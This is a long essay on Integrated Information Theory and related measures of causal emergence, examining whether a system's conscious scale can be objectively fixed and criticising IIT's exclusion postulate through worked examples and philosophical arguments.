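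### The winning scale depends on the state

Marshall and colleagues analyse this pair only when both units are off. When both are on, the same formulas favour the micro scale. Each unit now depends strongly on the other, because if one were off, the other would stay on with a probability of only 0.05. Cutting both inputs reduces the probability that both stay on from 0.9025 to 0.25. The loss is 1.67 ibits on the effect side and 1.83 on the cause side, and the pair's φs is the smaller of the two, 1.67. α has a φs of 0.90, and no other single unit made from the pair could have more than 1.

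If the two units differed very slightly, breaking the tie between cuts, the pair's φs would drop to about 0.84, below the value of about 0.86 for a single micro unit. The pair would then no longer be maximally irreducible within, so α would not be admissible, and the micro scale would still be selected.

So the TPM alone doesn't determine the scale. According to IIT, this system consists of one macro unit while A and B are off, and of micro units once they are both on. The analyst still can't choose the scale, because the state is as much a fact about the system as the TPM is. But a system's scale can change when its state does. An estimate such as minicolumns over 30 milliseconds would depend on the brain's winning scale staying the same while its activity changes.

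### Two larger examples

The second example in the 2026 paper uses coarse-graining. It has four units in two pairs, AB and CD, and all four are off. When all four are off, each unit comes on with probability 0.05. This probability rises by 0.01 if the unit itself is on, by 0.1 if the other unit in its pair is on, and by 0.8 if *both* units in the other pair are on.

At the micro scale, the best systems are the two horizontal pairs, each with a φs of 0.044. All four units together have 0.020, and a single unit has 0.004. The pairs therefore qualify as macro units, and the whole set, taken as four micro constituents, does not. Marshall and colleagues made A and B into α, and C and D into β, with each macro unit on only when both its constituents are. The probabilities for α follow from the micro rules:

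| α now | β now | Probability that α is on next |
|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | 0.007 |
| On | Off | 0.026 |
| Off | On | 0.79 |
| On | On | 0.92 |

β behaves in the same way towards α, so each macro unit roughly copies the other. With both off, the probability that both stay off is 0.986. Cutting the connections in both directions lowers it to 0.365, and the logarithm of the ratio is 1.436. The selectivity of the cause is 0.699, which gives a φs of 1.004.

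That is more than 20 times the best micro score. The analyst does cut the highest-scoring system here, so the comparison is fairer than in the two-unit case, although the cut still runs only between α and β, not inside them.

The third example uses black-boxing. It has eight units, all on, in two halves that mirror each other. In the left half, C turns on if either A or B is on, and A and B roughly copy G, which is C's counterpart in the right half. A signal therefore takes two steps to get from G to C, and two more to get back. D receives signals from A, B and C and weakly influences A and B.

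The micro system with the highest φs, 0.135, consists of A, C, E and G (or an equivalent set). The left half has a φs of only 0.030, but it still qualifies as a macro unit because the stronger system includes units from the right half and so is not contained in the left. Marshall and colleagues defined the state of each half by the state of its output unit, C or G, over two micro steps. The resulting system of two macro units has a φs of 1.118.

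In both of the larger examples, the researchers scored every possible micro system but only one macro system. They acknowledge this and conclude only that the maximum lies at some macro scale and is at least as high as the score they found. A full search is infeasible for the black-boxing example, because four constituents over two steps allow about 10⁷⁷ mappings for each macro unit. The examples establish that φs can peak above the micro scale, but not that anyone can find the peak, even in a system of eight units with a known TPM.

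### Why grouping can raise φs

Noise and degeneracy both lower φs, as they lower EI, because they reduce selectivity. Marshall, Grasso and colleagues measured this in a system of four units in which every state had one cause and one effect. The system had 4 ibits of intrinsic information on both the cause side and the effect side. When they made one unit noisy, so that it entered its usual next state only 60% of the time, both values fell to about 1.95 ibits. When they instead gave that unit the same input–output rule as another, the system stayed deterministic but became degenerate. The effect value fell to 3 ibits and the cause value to 1.5, because two previous states could now have led to the present one.

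Coarse-graining can reverse both kinds of loss. If several improbable micro states are grouped into one macro state, the macro state's probability is their sum. If several causes have the same effect, treating them as one cause removes the doubt about which of them occurred. In the four-unit example, whether only C or only D is on makes little difference to A and B, and the macro model treats the two cases as one.

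Black-boxing can also increase integration. A micro unit that only relays a signal is an easy place to cut the system. Absorbing it into a macro unit removes that weak point, and the remaining units connect to one another more directly.

Grouping units also lowers the maximum possible φs, because the loss from a cut can't exceed the number of connections it severs, and a system with fewer units has fewer connections. Two macro units can therefore have a φs of at most 2. A macro system scores higher than its micro system only when the gain in selectivity and integration outweighs this lower maximum. This is easiest when the micro units are noisy, redundant or connected mainly in chains, and hardest when they are reliable and densely connected.

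### Results with the older measure

Two earlier papers reached similar conclusions with Φ as IIT then defined it. Φ measured how much a cut changed all of a system's mechanisms, which were sets of units with a cause and an effect that smaller sets could not account for. *Can the macro beat the micro?* (2016) showed that Φ could peak at a coarse scale when researchers averaged over groups of similar, noisy or degenerate units. Marshall and colleagues' 2018 paper on black-boxing extended the result to groups of unlike units, including groups in systems without noise.

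Its clearest example has three XOR gates, each of which turns on when exactly one of its two inputs is on. Every signal between gates passes through a relay that delays it by one step, so the three gates and six relays make nine micro units. One relay's state doesn't help predict its gate's next state, which depends equally on the gate's other input. The two relays feeding a gate together determine its next state, but their information about the past splits into two separate facts, one for each relay. So the relays form no mechanisms, alone or in pairs, and Φ is only 0.25.

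When Marshall and colleagues put each gate and its relays into a black box that updates every two steps, pairs of gates become mechanisms. Each pair specifies the past state of all three gates and the next state of the third. Any cut now disrupts all three mechanisms instead of one, and Φ rises to 1.875. They argue that reductionists confuse two roles of the micro units. The units are necessary as constituents of the larger mechanism, but they may have no causal power of their own in the system. A reductionist could reply that two relays do jointly determine what their gate does next, and that only the definition of a mechanism excludes this joint effect.

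Grouping elements into larger units doesn't always raise Φ. The same paper describes a system of 55 NOR gates (which turn on only when all their inputs are off) in five groups of 11. At the level of individual gates, the system has a Φ of 0.453. Larger units that act as AND and OR gates give 0.080, and units that take a majority vote give 2.333. Almost all the other groupings have a Φ of exactly 0.

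The paper also applies the method to a published model of the proteins that control cell division in fission yeast. Of 124,176 macro descriptions, only about 0.22% had a Φ above 0 in a typical state. The researchers found 33 local maxima, descriptions with a higher Φ than any that differed from them by one small change. Most were temporary and appeared in an average of 2.5 of the eight states examined. Five, including the micro model, lasted through all eight. IIT gives only the highest maximum a role in consciousness, but the result suggests that the scales at which Φ has a local maximum can change with the state in a model of a real biological system too.

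Both papers guarded against gerrymandered units by cutting between micro units, often through the middle of a macro unit. The 2026 procedure tests the units first and then cuts only between them, which fits better with IIT's view that the system exists as a set of macro units. But this change greatly affects the scores. If the old kind of cut severed the connections between the two AND units, A and B, inside α, and the rest of the current formula stayed the same, the probability that α stays off would fall only from 0.997 to 0.981. Its φs would be about 0.02 instead of 0.788. α would still score higher than the pair, but by a factor of about four instead of more than 150.

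## Testing whether the winning scale survives a change of measure

Which scale scores highest depends partly on the formula used. Barrett and Mediano argue that only one formula should fit IIT's axioms and postulates, because the theory says that integrated information is identical to the quantity of consciousness. What Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues describe as weak IIT can allow several formulas, because it looks only for correlates of consciousness in particular experiments. In the full theory, the highest-scoring scale should stay the same when researchers refine the details of the formula.

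### A reversal inside IIT

IIT's own proponents have provided a test. In April 2026, Marshall, Findlay and colleagues published the full procedure for macro units, and Mayner and colleagues published a revised φs. William Marshall and Giulio Tononi worked on both papers.

The revision starts from a unit that copies its own state without error. Under the earlier formula, this unit has a φs of 1 ibit, the maximum, because an experimenter who sets it to 0 and then to 1 sees that its state makes a difference. But if the unit is on and left alone, it stays on forever. Mayner and colleagues argue that such a unit has no alternatives from its own perspective, so its state can't make a difference. IIT requires causal power to be intrinsic, so they want the formula to check that a system supplies its own alternatives.

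They call the new quantity intrinsic differentiation:

intrinsic effect differentiation = −log₂ *p*(effect | present)

It is 0 when the effect is certain and 1 ibit when the effect has a probability of one half. The cause side has the same form but uses the probability of the specified cause given the present state. The formula keeps the older quantity, which Mayner and colleagues rename intrinsic specification. By the principle of minimal existence, φs cannot exceed the smallest of these values.

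The two requirements conflict. For a unit that keeps its state with probability *p*, specification is *p* log₂ 2*p* and differentiation is −log₂ *p*. A perfect copier (*p* = 1) now has a φs of 0, and the maximum φs is 0.427, at *p* = 0.744.

This changes which time step wins, even for a single unit. Take the earlier unit that keeps its state nine times in ten, and treat several micro steps as one macro step, with the unit's last state as the state of the whole window:

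| Micro steps per macro step | Probability of keeping its state | Earlier φs | Revised φs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.82 | 0.59 | 0.29 |
| 3 | 0.76 | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 0.70 | 0.35 | 0.35 |

The earlier formula favours the shortest step, as before. The revised one needs some noise, so three steps score higher than one.

Mayner and colleagues' own example is the pair of noisy AND units. Each unit comes on with probability *p* if both are off, *p* + 0.01 if only its neighbour is on, and 1 − *p* if both are on. With the noise *p* at 0.05 and both units off, the macro unit α (on only when both are on) originally had a φs of 0.788, against 0.005 for the pair. But α stays off with probability 0.997, and −log₂ 0.997 is about 0.004, so its revised φs is only 0.004. The pair is less predictable. It stays off with probability 0.9025, which gives a differentiation of 0.15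 ibits, far more than the 0.005 it loses when cut. Its φs therefore remains 0.005, which is now higher than α's.

Mayner and colleagues report that α wins only when *p* is above 0.096. The threshold calculated directly from their formulas is lower, about 0.056, but the pair wins at *p* = 0.05 with either threshold.

They compare the pair with only one of its 14 possible mappings, however, and IIT tells the analyst to use whichever mapping scores highest. The same formulas give the following results for the others:

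| Description (both units off, *p* = 0.05) | Earlier φs | Revised φs |
|---|---|---|
| Two micro units | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| One unit, on when both are on (α) | 0.788 | 0.004 |
| One unit, on when A is on | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| One unit, on when at least one is on | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| One unit, on when exactly one is on | 0.004 | 0.004 |

So a macro unit still wins at this time step, but a different one. If only A is on, the old winner is off and the new winner is on. In IIT, a complex's intrinsic units account for its experience, so a different winner means a different account of that experience.

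Mayner and colleagues also re-examined a network of six micro units. All six together formed a complex under the earlier formula, and they still do under the new one.

IIT's proponents could say that the revision corrects a mistake, so the old formula is not an equally good option. That is fair, and the argument from the copying unit has some appeal. But specification still depends on states that the analyst sets, including states the copying unit would never enter by itself, while differentiation does not count those states as alternatives. It isn't obvious that intrinsicality requires this combination. For now, any scale calculated with φs is provisional, even for two units with a known TPM.

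### What a dozen measures of causation agree on

Outside IIT, the broadest comparison is *Consilience in Causation*, in which Comolatti and Hoel found causal emergence with over a dozen measures. The survey *Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems* summarizes their conclusion as "causal emergence does not depend on the choice of measure". Comolatti and Hoel's evidence supports this in the sense that every measure scores some macro scale above the micro scale, but not in the sense that every measure gives its highest score to the same scale.

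They chose the macro scale in advance rather than searching for the best grouping. Because their 16-state system always alternated between the same two groups, the two-group model was perfectly deterministic and had no degeneracy, however much noise they added inside the groups. They leave open how to find a system's natural scale, and say that nobody knows how far the measures might disagree in other systems. In a second model, made of noisy logic gates, most of the measures showed emergence.

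Nor are the measures a dozen independent witnesses. Almost all of them combine sufficiency and necessity, and under certain assumptions three of Judea Pearl's measures turn out to be the same as three older ones, which Comolatti and Hoel trace to Eells, the philosopher David Lewis and the psychologist Patricia Cheng. Cheng's measure is Eells's (sufficiency plus necessity minus 1) divided by necessity, and Lewis's is Eells's divided by sufficiency. The divisions are enough to change the winner. Suppose a causal relation had these values at three scales:

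| Scale | Sufficiency | Necessity | Eells | Cheng | Lewis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Micro | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.33 |
| First macro | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.44 |
| Second macro | 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 |

All three measures rank both macro scales above the micro scale, but Cheng's measure is highest at the first macro scale, while the other two are highest at the second. EI and CP differ in the same way for the system with a three-state cycle.

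Comolatti and Hoel see the shared ingredients as a sign that the measures track something real about causation. They may be right, and that would explain why noisy micro models so often score lower than cleaner macro ones, but it would not provide a way to choose between two macro scales.

### Scales that run by their own rules

Other researchers define the right scale without looking for the strongest causes. Rosas, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *Software in the natural world*, look for levels that are self-contained. Their model is software. When a computer runs the command c = a + b, the value of c depends on the values of a and b and not on what individual electrons are doing. They define three kinds of self-containment, or closure:

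- A level has informational closure if its own past predicts its future as well as the complete micro past does.
- Causal closure compares two ways of sorting histories. One sorts the macro histories by the macro future they predict, and the other sorts the micro histories by the same macro future. The level is causally closed if the two sets of classes match one to one, because every difference that matters to the level is then visible at that level.
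- Computational closure sorts the micro histories by the *micro* future they predict, and requires that merging some of those classes produce the macro level's own classes.

Rosas and colleagues prove that the first two are equivalent. For macro levels that group the states of a single moment, the first two also imply the third, but not the reverse.

One of their examples is a gas in two connected chambers. At each step, one molecule is chosen at random and moves to the other chamber with probability *q*. If 10 of 40 molecules are on the left and *q* is 1, the number on the left falls with probability 1/4 and rises with probability 3/4, regardless of which ten they are. The count is therefore closed, and tracking individual molecules does not help predict or control it.

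Closure is close to the dynamical consistency described earlier, and it usually holds at several levels at once. For example, when a walker moves at random around a network of tightly knit communities, its exact position is one closed level, the community it is in is a second, and the size of that community is a third. A description with only one state is also always closed, but it is useless. Closed levels form a lattice, and the criterion does not select one of them.

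The approach also gives an unexpected result for the system with seven scrambling states and one fixed state. All 877 groupings that keep the fixed state in its own group are closed, since the seven scrambling states behave identically. Rosas and colleagues treat levels as equivalent if they carry out the same computation, and all 877 do, because even at the micro level the future depends only on whether the system is in the fixed state. By this criterion the two-group model is equivalent to the micro model, even though it scores much higher on EI and CP.

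*Information Closure Theory of Consciousness*, which Acer Chang and colleagues published in 2020, proposes that a conscious process is informationally closed with respect to its environment at some coarse scale while still carrying a good deal of information about that environment. For instance, a pattern of brain activity might model a moving ball so well that observing the ball would not improve a prediction of the pattern's next state. A clock in a sealed box is also closed, but trivially, because it carries no information about what is outside. This theory and IIT both predict consciousness at a coarse scale, but they could easily predict different ones, because closure does not depend on causal strength.

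### Wholes that predict more than their parts

In 2020 Fernando Rosas and colleagues proposed a criterion based on synergy, which is information that several parts carry jointly and none carries alone. The analyst picks a macro feature *V*, such as the centre of a flock, and calculates:

Ψ = *I*(*V* now; *V* next) − Σ *I*(part now; *V* next)

A positive Ψ is sufficient for emergence. Suppose two units change at random, but their parity (whether exactly one of them is on) always stays the same. The current parity then provides 1 bit of information about the next parity, while either unit alone provides none, so Ψ is 1 bit.

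The formula has a known flaw in that it subtracts information shared by several parts once for each part. Suppose ten birds always share one of two equally likely headings and never turn. The flock's heading gives 1 bit about the flock's future heading, and each bird's heading gives the same bit. The formula subtracts that bit ten times, so Ψ is 1 − 10 = −9. Sas, Rosas and colleagues (2026), in *Improved estimators of causal emergence for large systems*, add the repeated information back in stages. Their first correction restores nine of the ten subtracted bits, which brings Ψ to 0.

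They tried this on simulated flocks of ten, with the flock's centre as the macro feature:

| Flock | Ψ, uncorrected | Ψ, first correction |
|---|---|---|
| Rigid circling, no avoidance of neighbours | −1.39 | 0.66 |
| Intermediate, most like real flocks | 0.63 | 0.78 |

A third flock, whose members strongly avoided one another and moved almost at random, scored 0.34 and hardly changed. The correction made emergence clearly detectable in the rigid flock, where it had not been detectable before. With every correction applied, the rigid flock scored higher than the intermediate one, which Sas and colleagues had not expected. For schools of ten real fish, the first correction raised Ψ from about 0 to 0.98.

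Uncorrected Ψ tends to miss emergence rather than falsely detect it, so a positive value is still evidence of emergence. The reversed ranking is more worrying for anyone comparing scales. The corrections also require a definition of the information that parts share, and researchers have proposed many. Sas and colleagues used the smallest amount that any one part provides. Ψ also can't find a scale by itself, because a researcher must first propose a candidate variable, such as the centre of the flock.

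### Discarding weak patterns instead of grouping states

Jiang Zhang and colleagues (2025) use a criterion that needs no groups. They start from the singular values of the TPM, which are the strengths of the independent patterns that make it up. If every state leads to a different state, all the singular values are 1 and one could run the system backwards. Scrambling and merging push some of them towards 0. *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* describes how the analyst averages the singular values (after raising them to a chosen power, which is 1 below), discards those under a threshold, and averages the rest. The degree of emergence is the increase in the average.

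The system with seven scrambling states and one fixed state has two singular values of 1 and six of 0. Dropping the zeros raises the average from 0.25 to 1, and the two remaining patterns correspond to the two groups of states. Any threshold between 0 and 1 gives the same answer. For the earlier system with three nearly fixed states and one fixed state, the answer depends on the threshold. Its singular values are 1, 1, 0.97 and 0.97, so there is no emergence at a threshold of 0.5, but there is a little at 0.98, where only two patterns are kept.

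The retained patterns are not yet macro states, because the simplified table can contain negative numbers and so is not a TPM. To get a scale, Zhang and colleagues use another algorithm that groups the states, with the patterns as a guide.

### One pair of units under every criterion

The AND pair is small enough to score by all of these criteria. The calculation of Ψ below assumes that each of the four micro states is set equally often.

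| Criterion | One-unit description it favours | Result |
|---|---|---|
| EI | On when both are on | 0.75 bits, against 0.71 for the two micro units |
| Earlier φs | On when both are on | 0.788 |
| Revised φs | On when at least one is on | 0.15 |
| Exact closure | On when exactly one is on | No other mapping qualifies |
| Synergy (Ψ) | On when both are on | 0.11 |
| Reversibility | None directly, but it fits "both on" | Singular values of 1.56, 0.91, 0.01 and 0.006 |

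Exact closure makes the oddest choice, a description that records only whether the two units match. The probability that exactly one unit will be on at the next step is 0.095 if the units match now and 0.104 if they differ. These probabilities are the same whichever unit is on, so the description has its own transition rule. But that rule is nearly trivial, because the next state barely depends on the present one. The "both on" description narrowly fails exact closure, because the probability that both units will be on next differs by 0.0005 between micro states that it groups together as off. An analyst who tolerates errors of 0.001 would accept it. *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* allows such tolerances and leaves the analyst to set them.

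Some of this disagreement does no harm to the idea of an objective scale, because the criteria answer different questions. A scale's future can be easy to predict from its own states even if its causes are weak. Someone who accepts IIT's postulates can therefore set closure and synergy aside as answers to questions about prediction. The disagreement between the two versions of φs is harder to dismiss, because both are meant to answer the same question.

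The November 2026 paper on generalised emergence notes that EI, synergy and singular values can rank the same system differently. It argues more broadly that a view of a system can be best only relative to a chosen attribute and a set of constraints. Choosing the optimum makes the result less dependent on the observer, but someone must first choose what to optimise. Proponents of IIT would reply that experience itself supplies the attribute, through the axioms, but this reply is weakened because the axioms do not lead to a single formula.

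Whether a measure averages over transitions can also matter. *Flickering Emergences* (Varley, 2022) studies a four-unit network whose effectiveness, an average over transitions, is greater when its units are grouped into pairs. Knowing the present state normally makes the next one less surprising, but for some transitions, which Varley calls misinformative, it makes the next state more surprising. About 53% of the transitions that were informative at the micro scale became misinformative at the macro scale. Varley found that a measure based on synergy also varies, or flickers, from transition to transition, and argues that this need not disqualify a theory of emergence. φs avoids the averaging, but its winning scale can change from moment to moment.

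### Ties

Even with one agreed formula, two candidates can share the highest score. Ties have been a known problem in IIT for a decade, first in its account of what an experience is like. In IIT 3.0, the previous version, each mechanism in a system contributed to experience through a cause and an effect. These were probability distributions over past and future states, selected for having the most integrated information. Krohn and Ostwald (2016) showed in *Computing Integrated Information* that several distributions could tie, and that the Φ of the whole system could depend on which one the analyst picked. In a later paper on IIT's non-uniqueness problem, Jake Hanson and Sara Walker showed that, because of such ties, small networks of logic gates could each have many different values of Φ.

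Moon (2019), in *Exclusion and Underdetermined Qualia*, asks why there has to be a single winner. IIT's argument had been parsimony, the principle that one should not multiply causes unnecessarily. Moon replies that the smallest necessary number of causes might be two. He thinks it is better to argue from experience. If one mechanism contributed two different distributions, one might produce red and the other blue in the same part of the visual field, and experiences do not overlap in that way. This is a reason for IIT to require a unique winner, but it doesn't guarantee that the formula will produce one.

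Researchers have proposed at least three rules for breaking the tie, summarised in *Conscious Causality, Observer–Observed Simultaneity, and the Problem of Time*. Krohn and Ostwald would choose the candidate with the fewest elements, while IIT's creators initially chose the one with the most. Moon would choose the one that makes a difference.

IIT 4.0 changes the problem by having a system specify one cause state and one effect state instead of whole distributions. Where ties remain, it generally applies the principle of maximal existence again. For example, when two cuts tie for minimum partition, it selects the one with the larger total loss. This policy is consistent, but it can't separate candidates that are mirror images of each other, because they match on every quantity one could calculate with the theory. The eight-unit example of black-boxing contains such a pair. Its best micro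 system is A, C, E and G, and swapping A for B gives an overlapping system with the same φs. The tie doesn't affect the result there, because a macro system has a higher φs than both.

Proponents can also answer that exact ties need perfect symmetry, which real brains do not have. This is probably true, but then minute differences between neurons would decide the winner. Kleiner and Tull (2020), in *The Mathematical Structure of Integrated Information Theory*, raise the possibility of a more thorough repair, rewriting the algorithm with tools from category theory that mathematicians already use to prove that an object exists and is unique. They do not carry it out.

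### Checking a claimed maximum

A reader who meets the claim that some scale is *the* scale of a system can put it through these checks:

- **Search.** Find out which mappings and time steps the analyst compared. Beating the micro model shows only that the maximum is not at the micro scale.
- **Origin of the candidate.** Check whether the method found the macro scale or somebody supplied it, as with the centre of a flock.
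- **Formula.** Recalculate with each version of the measure that its proponents still defend.
- **Settings.** Vary every threshold, tolerance and exponent, as well as the intervention distribution, and see whether the winner changes.
- **Margin.** Compare the winner's lead with the uncertainty in the TPM. By the revised φs, the AND pair beats α by 0.001, and raising *p* from 0.05 to 0.06 reverses the result.
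- **States.** Repeat the calculation for the states the system often enters. If the score is an average, look at individual transitions too.
- **Ties.** Ask whether any overlapping candidate has the same score, and whether the analyst fixed the tie-breaking rule beforehand.
- **Question.** When two criteria disagree, work out whether they claim to measure the same thing. Only then does the disagreement count against either of them.

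## Judging the rule that only the maximum counts

A scale that passed all these checks would have the highest φs of any description of the system, but it might not be the only conscious one. Under IIT's exclusion postulate, scales with lower φs have no experience. IIT's proponents argue that experience is definite, that the same causal power must not be counted twice, and that among competing candidates the one that exists is the one that exists the most.

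### From a definite experience to a single grain

The axiom that experience is definite can accommodate some experiences that seem indefinite. Someone who glances at a speckled hen does not see a specific number of specks, such as 150. The philosopher Hedda Hassel Mørch (2025), in *Why Consciousness Can’t Overlap*, suggests that this person is definitely having an experience of an indefinite number of specks. The philosopher Tim Bayne (2018) was more critical of the axioms, arguing that some are not self-evident and that others have too little content to constrain a theory.

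The second complaint seems right about exclusion. A country has a definite border, and so does each province inside it. As Mørch points out, a conscious system with a definite border could likewise have a conscious part with its own definite border. Similarly, even if every experience must have a definite grain, one piece of cortex could support one experience at the scale of neurons and another at the scale of minicolumns.

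It isn't obvious that a definite experience needs a single grain. A town's population is the same number whether the census totals it by person, household or street, and if consciousness depended on a quantity like that, nobody would have to choose a grain. But φs varies with the grain, and so does the structure of causes and effects. Because IIT identifies each experience with one particular structure, its proponents have a good reason to assign each experience a single grain. That reason still leaves room for a second experience at a second grain.

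Introspection doesn't help much in judging this rule. Tononi and colleagues describe a pianist who sees the keyboard in colour and does not also have a lesser experience of the same scene in black and white. The philosopher James Blackmon (2021), in *Integrated Information Theory, Intrinsicality, and Overlapping Conscious Systems*, replies that this describes only one experiencer. If another system in the same brain had the black-and-white experience, the first would not notice, and each would believe it was the only one.

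Mørch thinks conscious systems cannot overlap, but argues for this differently, building on work by the philosopher Gregory Miller. The argument starts from David Hume's view that a subject is just a bundle of experiences. A bundle is a complete subject only if its experiences are unified with one another and with no others. Suppose one subject has experiences A, B and C, and a smaller one has only A and B. The first requires A and B to be unified with C, and the second requires them not to be, so the two cannot both exist. The philosopher Luke Roelofs avoids the contradiction by counting any unified set of experiences as a subject, even if it is part of a larger one.

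Mørch's argument doesn't fully support exclusion, although it has no obvious gap like the one between IIT's axiom and postulate. It rules out two subjects sharing some of their experiences. Candidates at different grains share tissue, but the argument applies to them only if sharing tissue means sharing experiences. It also doesn't establish which of two overlapping candidates is conscious, so it gives no reason to favour the one with the higher φs.

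### Counting causal power twice

*Consciousness* (2014) states the second argument in terms of time. A mechanism that has effects at a fine time grain cannot have additional effects at a coarser one, because that would count the difference it makes more than once. *Only what exists can cause* generalises this into a principle of "no free existence", under which each unit can support the causal power of only one conscious entity.

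The rule is sensible as a way to avoid double counting. A household's income consists of its members' incomes, so an economist who added both to the national total would get too high a figure. Similarly, nobody should add the φs of a set of neurons to the φs of the minicolumns they form and call the result the tissue's total causal power. But the household and its members all still have incomes. Exclusion makes the much stronger claim that only one level, the neurons or the minicolumns, supports an experience.

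IIT also allows some sharing of units. Inside a complex, unit A can have its own cause and effect while contributing to those of the pair AB and the trio ABC. IIT adds up the φ values of all of these, and of the relations between them, to get the quantity of consciousness. Its proponents can say this isn't double counting because each group has to specify something that its parts do not. But the same is true of an overlapping system with a φs above 0. They could add that A, AB and ABC all belong to one entity, whereas an overlapping system would be a second entity. That difference is real, but pointing to it only restates what exclusion forbids.

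Tononi and the neuroscientist Christof Koch have also defended exclusion by appealing to parsimony. Blackmon replies that recognising the left and right halves of a cake does not give anyone more cake. He adds that exclusion is less parsimonious than it looks, because it divides physically identical systems into conscious and unconscious ones.

In *Only what exists can cause*, "no free existence" follows from three other principles. One requires a reason why an entity is this one and not another. Under a second, candidates with all the same properties are a single entity. Neither rules out a lower-scoring grain, because its φs differs from the winner's, so the two are not the same entity, and the lower grain could have its own reason for existing. Ruling it out therefore has to depend mainly on the third principle, maximal existence.

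### Deciding existence by a contest

The principle of maximal existence, under which only the candidate with the highest φs exists, is reasonably motivated. Any theory that gives consciousness a border should explain why the border is where it is, and a fixed threshold, such as a φs of 0.5, would be arbitrary.

Under IIT, a candidate with a φs of 0.99 does not exist for itself at all if it overlaps one with a φs of 1.00. Most quantities that come in degrees do not work like this. The highest mountain in a range, for example, does not stop the others from existing. If φs measures how much something exists, one would expect the first candidate to exist slightly less than the second.

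*Only what exists can cause* compares the principle to least action in physics. In classical mechanics, a thrown ball follows a path that minimises (more exactly, makes stationary) a quantity called action. Physicists can see that the ball takes only one path and need the principle only to work out which, but nobody has observed that a piece of brain tissue supports only one experience. Physicists could also discover that a prediction about the ball was wrong by filming it, but it is hard to see how anyone could discover that a prediction about a losing grain was wrong.

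A common worry about the rule is that nature would have to compare all the candidates. The essay replies that a maximum doesn't need to "throw its weight around" to find out whether it exists. *Information as Maximum-Caliber Deviation* (2026) similarly argues that exclusion identifies something already there, and that consciousness does not choose to occupy the maximal system. This answers the worry, but gives no reason to think that only the maximum counts.

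The rule for ties creates a further difficulty, because it preserves definiteness but not maximal existence. In 2022, Marshall and colleagues proposed that if two overlapping systems tie for the highest φs, neither is definite, each excludes the other, and the search continues without them. The two systems that would exist the most therefore do not exist, and one that exists less can take their place.

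### How a change elsewhere could end an experience

David Chalmers briefly raised another objection in 2016, which Mørch developed in *Is Consciousness Intrinsic?* (2019). In the usual philosophical sense, a property is intrinsic if having it does not depend on how other things are. A person's height is intrinsic, but being the tallest person in the room is not, because someone taller may walk in. Consciousness seems more like height. Removing the oxygen from a room makes people unconscious, but only by changing their brains. Under exclusion, consciousness is more like being the tallest, because whether a system is conscious depends on whether an overlapping system has more integrated information.

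In a hypothetical case, P is a set of neurons with an experience, and R is a neighbouring set of neurons connected to it. Someone gradually strengthens one connection inside R. Suppose this does not change P's neurons, their states, the signals they receive or P's φs.

| Connection inside R | φs of P | φs of P and R together | Which of them is conscious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original strength | 1.00 | 0.99 | P |
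| Slightly stronger | 1.00 | 1.00 | Neither |
| Slightly stronger again | 1.00 | 1.01 | P and R together |

By the last row, P has lost its own experience, although nothing in P has changed. In the middle row, because of the tie, the search moves to the next-best system, which might be a part of P with a φs of 0.40. The φs of the conscious system would then fall from 1.00 to 0.40 and rise to 1.01 as one connection changed smoothly.

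How much this matters depends on R. If R is one neuron, the new experience might be so similar to the old one that the change hardly matters. If R is most of a city, we have no reason to expect any resemblance. Mørch imagines brains connected in a regular grid, whose integrated information rises as it grows. When perhaps the trillionth brain joins, the grid comes to have more integrated information than any individual brain, and all the brains lose their separate experiences at once, even those too far away for the new connection to have affected them. Tononi told Mørch that noise in the connections would eventually stop the grid's integrated information from rising. Mørch answers that a grid without noise still seems possible in principle, and that even a noisy grid could exceed conscious elements that have less integrated information than a brain.

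IIT's search across grains makes the objection more serious by adding competitors. Grouping can raise φs so much that a large system with very little φs when its units are neurons might have far more when its units are brain regions or whole people. But the objection does not apply when the only competitor is the same tissue at another grain, because the choice between the two depends only on what is inside that tissue.

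Blackmon makes the point with physical duplicates, in what he calls the placement argument. *IIT's Scientific Counter-Revolution* (Fallon and Blackmon, 2021) illustrates it with a complex of three logic gates, ABC. Under IIT, the pair AB is not conscious, because it is part of ABC. Suppose someone builds an exact copy, AB*, and connects it to simple devices that send it the same signals that AB receives, at the same times. AB* goes through the same states as AB, but under IIT it is conscious, because no system that overlaps it has a higher φs.

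AB is then what philosophers call a zombie, an unconscious physical duplicate of a conscious being. Zombies usually appear only in arguments about what is conceivable, but exclusion implies that they probably exist. Blackmon draws another odd consequence. Someone who knows by introspection that they are conscious, and who also knows that IIT is true, could infer that no larger system containing them has a higher score, however much of the universe it includes.

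### IIT's reply and what it costs

IIT's proponents could accept that consciousness depends on a system's surroundings. Their axiom of intrinsicality says that experience exists for itself, and Mørch notes that this does not mean it is independent of everything else. Tononi also confirmed to Mørch that a change in background conditions can alter a system's integrated information without altering the system. Consciousness would therefore not be fully intrinsic under IIT even if exclusion were given up.

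The more ambitious reply is to deny that AB exists, in which case it cannot be an unconscious duplicate of anything. Fallon and Blackmon think this reply fits IIT's literature best. *Only what exists can cause* draws a "great divide of being" between complexes, which exist for themselves, and everything else, which exists only for an observer. A human body is not a complex, because although it probably has a higher φs than most sets of things that overlap it, part of its brain has a higher one. According to the essay, when a person is in dreamless sleep, not even a body exists in the absolute sense, only a collection of much smaller entities, though the body still exists for a friend who is watching.

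This is a large metaphysical commitment. In *We need to explain subjective experience*, Signorelli, Cea and Prentner (2026) interpret it to mean that a physical thing exists only if it is conscious, is part of something conscious, or is observed or manipulated by something conscious, a position they call eliminative idealism. Fallon and Blackmon ask what it implies for the universe, which has nothing outside it to affect. If the universe were a complex, nobody in it would be conscious. They suggest that IIT's proponents could say the universe exists only extrinsically. Some proponents may not see the commitment as a drawback, since Tononi and Boly subtitle their 2025 paper "A Consciousness-First Approach to What Exists".

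Even so, denying that AB exists does not remove the dependence on surroundings. AB* exists and AB does not, though they differ only in what they are connected to. If it was surprising that consciousness could depend on this, it is more surprising that existence could. The reply also relies on exclusion to show that AB does not exist, so it won't persuade anyone who doubts exclusion.

IIT's proponents have a better defence in the fact that other theories face much the same problem. Mørch argues that almost any theory must reject one of these claims:

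- Consciousness is intrinsic.
- Conscious systems do not overlap.
- Consciousness consists of more fundamental properties.

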